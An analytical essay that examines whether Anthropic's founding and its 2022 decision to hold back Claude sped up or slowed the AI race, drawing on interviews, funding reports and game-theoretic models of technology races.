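Four of Anthropic's seven founders, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, co-wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020. "Scaling Laws" reported that a language model's error in predicting the next word fell smoothly as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the training data and the computing power increased. A laboratory could therefore train small models cheaply and estimate a much larger model's error before paying to train it. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that the group had measured these trends on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion.

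The GPT-3 paper, also from 2020, put the forecast into practice. Brown was its first author and Ben Mann its second. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type and more than a hundred times GPT-2's 1.5 billion.

According to Hao, a model of that size was possible only because of a particular chain of events. Microsoft's executives wanted to invest in OpenAI, but Bill Gates was unimpressed by its work on games and robots. He wanted a system that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 some OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft then built OpenAI a supercomputer with ten thousand advanced chips, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some of Amodei's colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, which they thought more scientific and predictable.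 Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand at once, with support from Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders.

Amodei thought OpenAI needed a lead over less careful developers. He thought it should scale its language model as fast as possible but hold back the release, and use the time gained to make the model safe. The delay and the safety work depended on people he didn't control. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Amodei apparently felt that Altman had misled him.

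The same people had also worked on AI safety. The Amodeis told the Future of Life Institute that members of the group had worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of research questions for the field, and on the original method for training AI systems from human preferences. Christopher Olah had spent years studying what happens inside neural networks. Clark, as OpenAI's policy director, delayed the release of GPT-2's code by around nine months. They would probably have denied that scaling and safety were separate careers, and their 2022 description of the bet combines the two.

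### The charge of acceleration

Ellen thinks this history disqualifies the founders from the role they claim. He calls them moderate accelerationists, meaning people who sped AI up substantially while giving safety as their reason. He asks why they published the scaling laws and then the GPT-3 recipe, which showed competitors what to do, if they wanted development to be slow enough for safety research to keep up. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he attributes much of that to Amodei's circle.

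Ellen's essay argues one side, and he admits that it is "not a balanced analysis". He also concedes that Sutskever officially directed the scaling work and that Alec Radford, who led it with Amodei, had no particular commitment to safety. Both might have continued the work without Amodei's group, though perhaps with a smaller model or a year later. Ellen also believes that nobody can make AGI safe, so in his view no research by the founders could do much to offset the speed-up. A reader who thinks safety research can succeed would likely weigh the same facts differently.

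The founders' usual defence is that someone else would have scaled language models anyway. Hao's reporting counts against this. After OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. A similar request by researchers at Meta also failed. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal. However, DeepMind did put more resources into large language models because of GPT-3.

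Some evidence also supports the founders. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Amodei listed models of roughly GPT-3's size at DeepMind and Google, and thought there were others in China, South Korea and Israel. "It seems like everyone has one nowadays," he said. Other organisations could clearly build such models without ChatGPT to spur them, even if their executives were not yet spending without limit. But all of these models came after GPT-3, so they can't show how long the others would have taken without it. The founders' work most likely brought large language models forward by some months or a few years, and no one has a good way to narrow that range.

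Another defence concerns the "hardware overhang". If chips improve for years while nobody trains very large models, the first developer to do so can jump ahead suddenly, giving society little time to adapt. Scaling early reduces the room for such a jump and makes progress steadier. Paul Christiano thought in hindsight that this effect was real, and guessed it was worth more than all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Ellen replies that buying more chips leads manufacturers to build more, so scaling early also increases the chip supply that creates the overhang. A reader of his essay argues that if people who worry about AI refuse to work on it, the first effect is to leave the work to people who don't worry, and the delay gained may be small.

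The founders did all of this as OpenAI employees. OpenAI would have had GPT-3 and the scaling laws even if Anthropic had never existed, so this history is little help in judging whether founding the company added competitive pressure. It does show that the founders had already tried to build the most powerful model first and control its release. That control failed, and they took the failure as a reason to have their own company.

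### The argument for a new lab

The founders have never set out their case as a formal argument, but their interviews and published statements contain one with four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not the founders build it. Later evidence can test this only in part, because every large language model since 2020 came after GPT-3.
2. Some of the most important safety research needs models near the frontier. Evidence can test this, since researchers can check whether their findings depend on a model's size.
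3. A careful competitor can change how the rest of the industry behaves. Evidence can test this fairly well, because rivals publish their safety policies with dates.
4. The founders could not do this work properly inside OpenAI. Nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed, though OpenAI's later conduct offers hints.

The last premise comes from the founders' accounts of leaving OpenAI, not from their statements of strategy. Without it, the other premises would be equally good reasons to stay.

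"Coming regardless" can mean that powerful AI will arrive eventually or that it will arrive just as soon. The founders need only the first claim to justify wanting a place at the frontier. Whether they added competitive pressure depends on the second, which is much harder to support. Amodei said in 2025 that until recently only three, four or perhaps five companies, all American, could produce frontier models, and one more company is a large addition to a field that small.

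The need for large models is the best supported of the founders' reasons, and some of the evidence was available in 2022. Dario Amodei said that a model's overall error falls smoothly with size while particular abilities appear suddenly. A model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, but one with a hundred billion succeeded 70% or 80% of the time. Daniela Amodei said that small models gave incoherent false answers, while larger ones could give a consistent falsehood that a user would struggle to detect. People who studied only small models would have missed both changes. This shows that researchers need access to large models, but not that they need to own the company that trains them, or that the models must be the strongest in the world.

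Amodei compared large models to infrastructure, like a computing cluster or an office. He said they were "blank" at first and that what mattered was the safety work the company did on top of them. His sister described capabilities as a central pillar and safety research as a helix around it. Neither comparison accounts for the reaction of other companies, which may speed up their own work when a competitor trains a better model, though not when it rents an office.

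How much the research is worth also depends on how hard AI safety is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the company looks great to anyone who believes its methods can solve the problems, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond those methods. Good results on today's models can't settle whether the methods will work on far more capable ones.

On industry norms, Amodei's main evidence is that other companies adopted policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within months of its release. He also cites the decision to hold back the first Claude, which he says was partly meant to avoid starting a race.

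He has described the years since the split as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. The comparison is weak because the founders' departure also changed OpenAI. It lost many of the people who had argued for caution, so its later behaviour does not show what it would have done if they had stayed. Hao reports that new recruits from the safety community later replenished OpenAI's safety staff, which partly offset the loss.

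Zarkesh (2026) joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and resigned about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He believes the company was sincere in its founding premise that the world would be better off if people who understood AI's risks were the ones developing it. He also writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. That claim is second-hand, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 interview, in which capabilities were already the central pillar. It also conflicts with the deadline Hao reported.

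Zarkesh's main objection is to the logic of the premise that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, and so a reason to compromise on safety whenever caution would make it lose ground. He came to find it disturbing how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. The founders' argument for why careful people should enter the race includes no condition for leaving it.

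## What models of technology races imply about one more developer

The founders' argument for starting a lab leaves out how other labs would respond. Philosophers and economists have studied that response with small mathematical models. The best known was published eight years before Anthropic was founded.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

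A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it dislikes losing to another team. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team can see every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. So the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake,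 or at 1 if its lead is big enough.

When µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. The capabilities of the *n* teams divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 stretches with the same average length. The lead is one of these stretches, so it averages 1/(*n* + 1). With two teams, average safety is 0.33 and the chance of disaster is 67%. A third team lowers average safety to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster to 75%. Both results agree with the paper's formula for the risk, 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), which holds when µ is no greater than *e*. A fourth team adds another five percentage points and a fifth a little over three, so each new team adds less risk than the one before.

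Enmity between teams matters about as much as the number of teams. At an enmity of 0.5, the paper's general formula gives a risk of 42% with two teams and 53% with three, so three teams at that level are safer than two at an enmity of 1. A third team could therefore offset the risk it adds by making all the teams less hostile to one another. If the first two started at an enmity of 1, it would have to bring everyone's enmity down to about 0.75.

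The effect of extra teams can weaken or reverse when the teams know less. If no team knows even its own capability, the risk is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero whenever µ is at least *en*. With µ = 3 and *e* = 1, adding a second or third team creates no risk, but adding a fourth raises it to 25%. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this case, but by their formula this is true only once there are enough teams for the risk to be above zero.

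The reversal occurs when each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Only teams with low capability then take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to be one of them. At *e* = 0.5, three teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 2.7, that is, when differences in skill matter much more than what a team can gain by cutting corners. The risk has already fallen to about 10% by that point, so extra teams help mainly when there is little danger.

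Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most useful way to change the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to ensure that the halves "did not recall each other's capabilities". Anthropic's founders had measured OpenAI's scaling trends and built GPT-3, so in 2021 they knew OpenAI's capabilities about as well as anyone could. The split is therefore closest to the public case, in which an extra team adds risk.

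In this model, a new team makes the winner more careless, but the model leaves out timing, so it covers the effect of competitive pressure on safety and not its effect on how soon AI arrives.

### Models that include speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources split among firms, each of which divides its share between speed and safety. With more firms sharing the pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race to reach AGI even though doing so has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm may as well try to win, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part.

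In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each lab has its own computing power, rather than drawing on a shared pool, and chooses how much of it to spend on making its models more capable. Delay makes a catastrophe less likely because it gives safety research more time, but a racing lab counts only its own share of that benefit. A lab that delays also gives up some of its chance of winning the market. Adding a lab makes both problems worse, because each lab then bears a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to take customers from.

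Gan set the model so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Labs racing | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
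| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding the third lab causes most of the increase in risk here, since the labs reach their spending limit by the fourth. But the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. With 25% instead, the gap between a race and a coordinated pace shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The table also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, though total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

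In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when two competing firms would stop advancing a technology that could cause a disaster and end both firms' profits. Either firm can stop for good. The firms take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop too.

That limit depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If they find out too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The argument for the limit extends to more than two firms as long as they can all observe each other, so in this model adding a lab matters less than whether the others can see what it is doing.

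Information makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* and less dangerous in *Racing to Ruin* because the two models concern different information. Knowing a rival's capability tells a lagging team how much caution it must give up to win, while knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei described the situation in which the upper limit fails. In remarks Fudenberg and Koh quote, he said he would prefer a world in which all the labs slowed down, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

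### A cautious lab from inside the leader

*Racing to the Precipice* assigns a new team's ability at random from the whole range, whereas Anthropic's founders took part of the leader's ability with them. Suppose the leader's ability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6, with enmity 1, so that safety is 0.3. An unrelated team that enters at 0.4 changes nothing, because only the gap between the top two matters. A group that leaves the leader might reduce it to 0.85 and reach 0.7 itself, which would halve both the lead and the leader's safety. A spin-off is therefore worse than a typical newcomer if it gets close to its parent, and harmless if it stays well behind.

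It is also hard to say how much enmity the split created, because the founders had reasons that point in opposite directions. People who left because they thought their employer's leaders were dishonest would probably take a rival's success badly, and Hao's account of the phrase "unlike Sam" fits that. But anyone who mainly fears extinction should regard a rival's safe AI as far better than a disaster, which is low enmity by definition.

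Anthropic's founders' claim to be more careful than their rivals could make the race worse, according to a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025). In the model, the lab that deploys first takes the whole market, and every lab loses the same amount, *D*, in a catastrophe. If the labs are equally careful, *D* doesn't affect the decision to go first, because the expected loss is the same whoever does. A lab that thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has another reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals *D* × (own chance of safe AI − rival's chance of safe AI).

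Suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs 100, and a lab thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe. If it thinks its rival is just as safe, it will rush to deploy once the AI is worth about 11. If it thinks the rival's AI has only an 80% chance of being safe, the premium is 10 (the 10-point difference in risk times 100). That offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the lab will rush to deploy an AI worth almost nothing. The more it fears catastrophe, the stronger this effect becomes. Tan gives Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, as examples of leaders who justify going faster by claiming to be more careful than their rivals. They can't all be right, but one of them might be, and then it would be safer for that lab to go first.

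A cautious lab can help in some models. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a few developers that always follow safety precautions can ease a race if they have many connections to the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too. They also saw merit in a public lab with a mandate to put safety first. Anthropic is a private company, and its need to raise money makes a commitment to go slowly harder to believe.

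Gan calculated that if one of three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The 57% chance is also slightly higher than the 53% for two labs racing with no third lab, so by these figures adding a third lab does not reduce the risk, even if that lab barely races.

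In Gan's model, safety research in one lab does nothing for the others, so this comparison leaves out the main benefit Anthropic claims for itself. If Anthropic's research made its rivals' systems safer, the third lab could easily be worth having. Rivals also won't necessarily follow a lab that slows down a little. In Gan's model with three labs, they do so only if the prize for winning the market is more than three times what each lab would be worth anyway. With four labs, it must be more than eight times. Below those levels, the rivals speed up.

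### What "race dynamics" covers

Critics who say that Anthropic worsened "race dynamics" may mean any of four things, which can happen separately.

- **Hurrying rivals' releases.** A company afraid of losing customers may release a model sooner. If it saves the time on product design, little harm follows, but if it cuts safety testing, it is making the trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind. A new lab may therefore provoke the most carelessness when it overtakes someone.
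- **Attracting investment.** A new lab can bring in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. That money buys chips and pays researchers, which speeds up the industry even if no rival reacts.
- **Spreading know-how.** Labs learn from one another's papers and former employees, and from products that show what is possible. This mostly helps those behind. Gan found that if every lab published all its capability findings at once, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Real labs publish late, keep much to themselves and have foreign competitors who can read what they publish.
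- **Taking revenue from rivals.** Lost sales leave a rival with less to spend on research, and also with a stronger reason to catch up. The overall effect could go either way.

A lab that withholds a finished model takes no revenue from its rivals and does not push them to release their own models sooner. But it can still attract investment, and news of what it has built can still spread.

### Whether rival labs split the investment

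After Anthropic released Claude 3, the LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the company by arguing that, contrary to the usual worry, competition could reduce investment in AI. If OpenAI alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices, and investors would pour money into it. With several comparable labs, investors would split their money because they do not know which lab will win, and they would expect the winner to make lower profits. The post compares giving *X* billion dollars to OpenAI with giving a third of *X* to each of OpenAI and Anthropic, which reduces the total by a third.

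One of the argument's two claims is that investors have a limited amount of money for AI labs, so funding Anthropic leaves less for OpenAI. OpenAI seems to have feared something like this in 2024, when it asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round not to back Anthropic, xAI and other rivals, according to The Information. The request was not binding.

Investors' behaviour since then is strong evidence that the amount of capital is not fixed. In February 2026 OpenAI was close to completing a $100 billion round, about 15 times the size of its 2024 round, just as Anthropic closed a $30 billion round. At least a dozen of OpenAI's direct investors took part in Anthropic's round, according to Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026). By September Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion, and at least 95 investors held stakes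 in both, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026). WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026) put the overlap at about 42% of OpenAI's investors.

The number of shared investors overstates how much new money they supplied, because some bought their shares from employees or earlier investors, which puts no money into the company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The sums the two companies raised exclude such purchases. Anthropic's February 2026 round was more than 60 times as large as its $450 million Series C of May 2023, and OpenAI was raising even more at the same time.

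The author's other claim, that competition lowers the expected prize, has some support. Some of OpenAI's investors had begun to doubt its $852 billion valuation by the spring of 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Anthropic's rise is giving some OpenAI investors second thoughts*. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. One investor in both companies told the newspaper that OpenAI's valuation made sense only if it could go public at $1.2 trillion or more, which made Anthropic look cheap at $380 billion. These investors were shifting their hopes from OpenAI to Anthropic rather than giving up on the industry, and buyers of existing shares were competing for Anthropic's.

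Competition could reduce total investment only by making AI less profitable for the labs as a group, for example through a price war. In Gan's model, a third lab would have to shrink the prize for winning by about two-thirds to offset the risk it adds. The risk is 49% when three labs compete for a third of the usual prize, and 53% when two labs compete for the full prize. There is no sign of such a large loss of profits in the prices investors have paid. Anthropic alone was worth at least $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading.

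ChatGPT's success and rising demand would have drawn money into the industry anyway, so the growth in investment doesn't prove that Anthropic caused it. Without Anthropic, investors might have put the same sums into OpenAI and Google. But many funds bought stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI as a hedge, and a fund can usually invest more in total when it can split its money between companies. Anthropic probably increased investment in the industry, though nobody can say by how much.

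The LessWrong author also dismissed the worry that more labs would make it harder to agree on a pause, because no agreement "was happening anyway". That was a fair description in 2024, but in September 2026 Amodei called for the labs to slow development so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, soon said they supported the idea, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In that paper's model, two equally advanced firms can both hold back as long as neither has gone too far beyond what safety research can handle, partly because each knows that speeding up would restart the race.

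No such agreement existed two months later. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed on 29 September, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. If the labs do negotiate a limit, each will need to check that all the others are keeping to it, and Anthropic is one more company to check.

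## The decision not to release Claude in 2022

Anthropic says it held back a working chatbot from the public in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although the AI labs had not agreed to slow down together. Defenders often cite this as proof of Anthropic's good intentions, since few start-ups would withhold a product that could make them famous. Nearly all the testimony about the decision comes from Anthropic's own people, who gave it after ChatGPT's success had changed how the decision looked.

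### What Anthropic published in 2021 and 2022

The oldest evidence is from May 2021, about a year before Claude existed. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic wrote that it would make fundamental research advances and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people", a sentence Matuschak copied into his notes. Together with Dario Amodei's remark that research would come first, this publicly put research ahead of selling anything.

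Two papers from 2022 help date Anthropic's work on assistants. In April, Anthropic described how it had trained a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Paid workers chatted with the model and chose the better of two replies, and the researchers used those choices to retrain it. In one version of the method, they retrained it about once a week. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3. An August paper covered red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Paid workers made nearly 39,000 attempts to provoke harmful replies from models of several sizes.

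By the spring, Anthropic had an assistant that strangers could talk to, and that summer it published its search for the assistant's faults. These research papers show when the work was done, but they don't explain why the public couldn't use the assistant.

### Five later accounts

Anthropic described the decision in its statement of core views in March 2023, the month it released Claude. After several weeks at the company's headquarters, Roose (2023) gave another version that July in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*. Perrigo told the story for TIME in *Inside Anthropic* in 2024, after interviewing Amodei and nine senior employees.

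Tom Brown, one of the co-founders, recalled the episode in August 2025 on a podcast from Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder* has the transcript. Amodei discussed it again in a February 2026 podcast interview that NDTV covered.

| Account | Date | Timing | Reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2023 | Trained Claude in spring 2022 | To use it for safety research first |
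| Roose | July 2023 | Built Claude months before ChatGPT | Employees feared misuse |
| Perrigo | 2024 | Finished training in summer 2022, about three months before ChatGPT | To avoid triggering a race, and to continue safety testing |
| Brown, in InfoCaptor | August 2025 | Had a version in the chat program Slack about nine months before ChatGPT | Unsure a launch would be good for the world; could not have served many users |
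| Amodei, in NDTV | February 2026 | Had an early version before ChatGPT | Feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely |

The two dates, nine months before ChatGPT (the end of February 2022) and three months before (the end of August), probably conflict less than they seem to. Developers train an assistant in stages, first on a huge quantity of text and then on repeated rounds of human feedback, so they don't finish it on a single day. Anthropic could have put an early version into Slack in late February and had a much stronger one in the summer. Brown agreed with his hosts that Anthropic's hesitation over a launch came in summer 2022.

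The risk of misuse and the risk of a race were separate reasons not to release Claude. Misuse happens when someone harms other people with the chatbot, while a race depends on how rival companies respond to it, so a chatbot that nobody could misuse might still start a race.

Anthropic's 2023 explanation falls somewhere between the two. It appears in a paragraph about research that makes models more capable, most of which the company does not publish because it does not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Faster progress is also one of the harms people fear from a race, but Anthropic did not mention rivals cutting corners in that paragraph. By 2024 Perrigo was describing a wish to avoid a race, and in 2026 Amodei used the phrase "arms race".

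By then a race had clearly begun, and people tend to remember their old worries in light of later events. Someone who felt vaguely uneasy in 2022 about what a launch might set off could sincerely remember that in 2026 as fear of an arms race. The accounts could also all be true, since about 50 people worked there and they may have had different reasons.

### What the evidence supports

The usual account combines three separate claims: that Anthropic had a usable model before ChatGPT, that it deliberately held the model back, and that it did so for fear of a race.

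There is strong evidence that Anthropic had a usable model in 2022. The 2022 papers describe assistants of the right kind, though they can't show that any particular one became Claude. The hosts who interviewed Brown provide better evidence. When he mentioned the Slack version, one replied that Y Combinator had had it in its own Slack, and another remembered a colleague adding them to it. They gave no month, and they were friendly to Brown, who had come up through Y Combinator companies, but they volunteered the memory and had no obvious reason to invent it.

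Their remark also helps to establish who had access in 2022. Anthropic's staff did, and some people at Y Combinator most likely did too. The paid workers talked with Anthropic's research models but may never have used the version the staff called Claude. Nobody has published a fuller list, and whether anyone at OpenAI saw the model is disputed. "Usable" therefore means usable by a small number of people in a chat channel, not as a service for millions.

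There is also good evidence that Anthropic held the model back on purpose, though Brown's account leaves some doubt. All five accounts agree that the company saw a possible product and did not launch it. Perrigo describes Amodei weighing fame and fortune against the consequences and then deciding. Brown instead describes a group that "didn't know whether or not we wanted to launch it" and had not thought through its "theory of impact", meaning how the company would do any good. He added that the company had hesitated too long over building the systems a launch would need, and considered this a lesson for himself.

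Brown's account deserves more weight than Amodei's on this point because it is less flattering. Brown claimed no credit for restraint and admitted to confusion. If he is right, Anthropic failed to decide in favour of a launch rather than deciding against one, partly because it had real doubts about the effects.

The claim that fear of a race motivated the decision is the weakest of the three. It rests mainly on Amodei's own account of his motives, which he began giving about two years later, and no document from 2022 records it. Brown's doubt about whether a launch would be good for the world could equally reflect a fear of misuse. The founders probably did worry about a race, because the people who chose to leave OpenAI had already watched a release they thought premature, but it is unclear how much that worry influenced the decision in the summer of 2022.

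### Other explanations

Evidence from the time best supports the explanation that Anthropic planned to put research first. It had announced that plan in 2021, and the money it raised in April 2022, as the first Claude was taking shape, was also meant for experiments. Amodei has since told Fortune that when the founders started the company, they had no idea how, when or under what conditions it would make money. Without plans to sell anything, Anthropic would not have needed a special reason to hold Claude back.

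The plan doesn't fully explain the decision. Anthropic always meant to deploy its systems eventually, and by the summer of 2022 it had one it could deploy, so someone still had to judge that it was too early.

A lack of computing power and engineering is the explanation hardest to reconcile with the usual account. A chatbot needs expensive chips to produce its replies and software to spread the work across them when thousands of people write at once. Brown spent his first year building systems to train a model and finding the chips to train it on. He thinks that if Anthropic had tried to launch Claude in 2022, it "wouldn't have had the serving infrastructure". He didn't say whether the company was also short of chips, and nothing published in 2022 settles that question.

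Brown also explained that the infrastructure was missing because the company, unsure whether it wanted to launch, had put off building it. Anthropic's lack of capacity to launch was therefore partly a result of its restraint. This supports a weaker version of the defenders' account, in which Anthropic chose in the spring not to prepare for a launch and by the summer could not easily have managed one.

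Events after ChatGPT's release fit this reading. Amodei recalled thinking that "the arms race has kicked off", so Anthropic could now release its model. If fear of starting a race had been the only obstacle, it was gone on 30 November, yet Anthropic did not release Claude publicly until March. Roose found engineers still finishing a ChatGPT-style interface a few weeks before Claude 2 came out in July 2023.

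Anthropic's lack of a product team is hard to separate from its lack of infrastructure. It had around 50 people, most of them researchers and engineers hired to train models, and could spare few of them to work with customers. OpenAI had already been selling access to GPT-3 for two years.

There is good evidence that safety testing was still under way, but weaker evidence that this prevented a launch. The August paper shows a serious effort to find harmful behaviour, and Perrigo reports that Amodei chose to continue the testing. Anthropic acted similarly later, when it no longer had a race to prevent. Roose reports that Claude 2 took months to release, partly because Anthropic's testers kept finding new ways it could be dangerous. But no one has described a fault in the 2022 model that had to be fixed before the public could use it.

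Anthropic probably held Claude back for several of these reasons. It had put research first, had not built a service, was still testing, and doubted that a launch would do good, partly because it feared how competitors would react. Any of the practical obstacles would have delayed a launch by weeks or months, and the doubts kept the company from removing them.

### How much time the delay bought

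Amodei said in 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months" from the wait. He also said the wait was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. Perrigo put the likely loss in the billions of dollars.

Both estimates depend on when Anthropic could have launched. Anthropic took a little over three months after ChatGPT's launch to release Claude to the public. If it had needed the same time in 2022, a decision at the end of August would have led to a launch around the start of December, about when ChatGPT appeared, and holding Claude back would have gained no time. If it had begun preparing at the end of February, it could have launched in early June, almost six months before ChatGPT. The gain was therefore between nothing and about six months, and only if Anthropic's choices had no effect on when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

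Amodei's rule for ending the wait also limited what waiting could achieve. He called the period a "one-time overhang", in which Anthropic briefly had an edge it could choose not to use, and he treated another company's launch as permission to use it. He said a couple of other companies could also see the power of the models, most likely meaning models of their own. Anthropic could therefore postpone the race only until one of them released a chatbot.

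### The Georgetown paper

The delay became important to people outside Anthropic in October 2023, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*. Helen Toner, one of its three authors, worked at CSET and sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. *Decoding Intentions* was written mainly for governments and examined how policymakers can tell whether a rival state or a company means what it says about AI. It also covered military AI and American promises about "democratic AI".

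Its answer was the costly signal, an idea from the study of diplomacy. Toner and her co-authors listed four ways to send one:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a pledge to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as when someone builds expensive testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing checks on how a developer uses its chips.
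- Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time, as with an investment in models that are easier to understand.

The paper used two companies to illustrate signals from the private sector. With GPT-4, OpenAI had published a "system card", a document setting out the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Toner and her co-authors thought the earlier launch of ChatGPT had undercut the card's message. They wrote that the launch had created "a sense of urgency inside major tech companies" and led competitors to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews. *Who is Helen Toner*, a profile from the following month, quoted these passages.

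*Decoding Intentions* argued that Anthropic showed its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" by holding Claude back until another company had released something similar. The paper classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. It described Anthropic's aim as encouraging better norms in the industry, not winning a larger market share later.

They relied on the company for the facts. They wrote that Anthropic had waited in order to avoid "advanc[ing] the rate of AI capabilities progress", a phrase from its March 2023 statement. There it explains Anthropic's silence about its capabilities research, not the delay. Their inference was fair, but their paper can't serve as independent evidence of the motive.

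CSET also had ties to Anthropic. Its founder, Jason Matheny, was still one of Anthropic's trustees when the paper appeared. He had left CSET by 2021, and nobody has suggested that he influenced the paper. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she went to Georgetown. The people praising Anthropic's restraint thus came from much the same circle as the people who had practised it, though Toner's formal duty was to OpenAI, Anthropic's rival.

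### Altman's objection

Futurism, summarising a *New York Times* report, described an email in which Sam Altman said he had reprimanded Toner over the paper. He told her that it put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach.

The objection had some merit. A regulator investigating a company could use criticism from one of its own directors, and few directors publicly compare their company unfavourably with a competitor. But OpenAI's directors served a non-profit whose purpose was to make AI benefit everyone, and Toner, who had written the paper in her job at Georgetown, defended it as academic work. She might still have expected people to read it as a statement from OpenAI's board.

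Toner has said that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told the *New Yorker* that he had gone about it clumsily but had not tried to manipulate anyone. The board dismissed him on 17 November, but he returned within days. Toner resigned, and in May 2024, in her first long interview about the affair, she accused him of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024).

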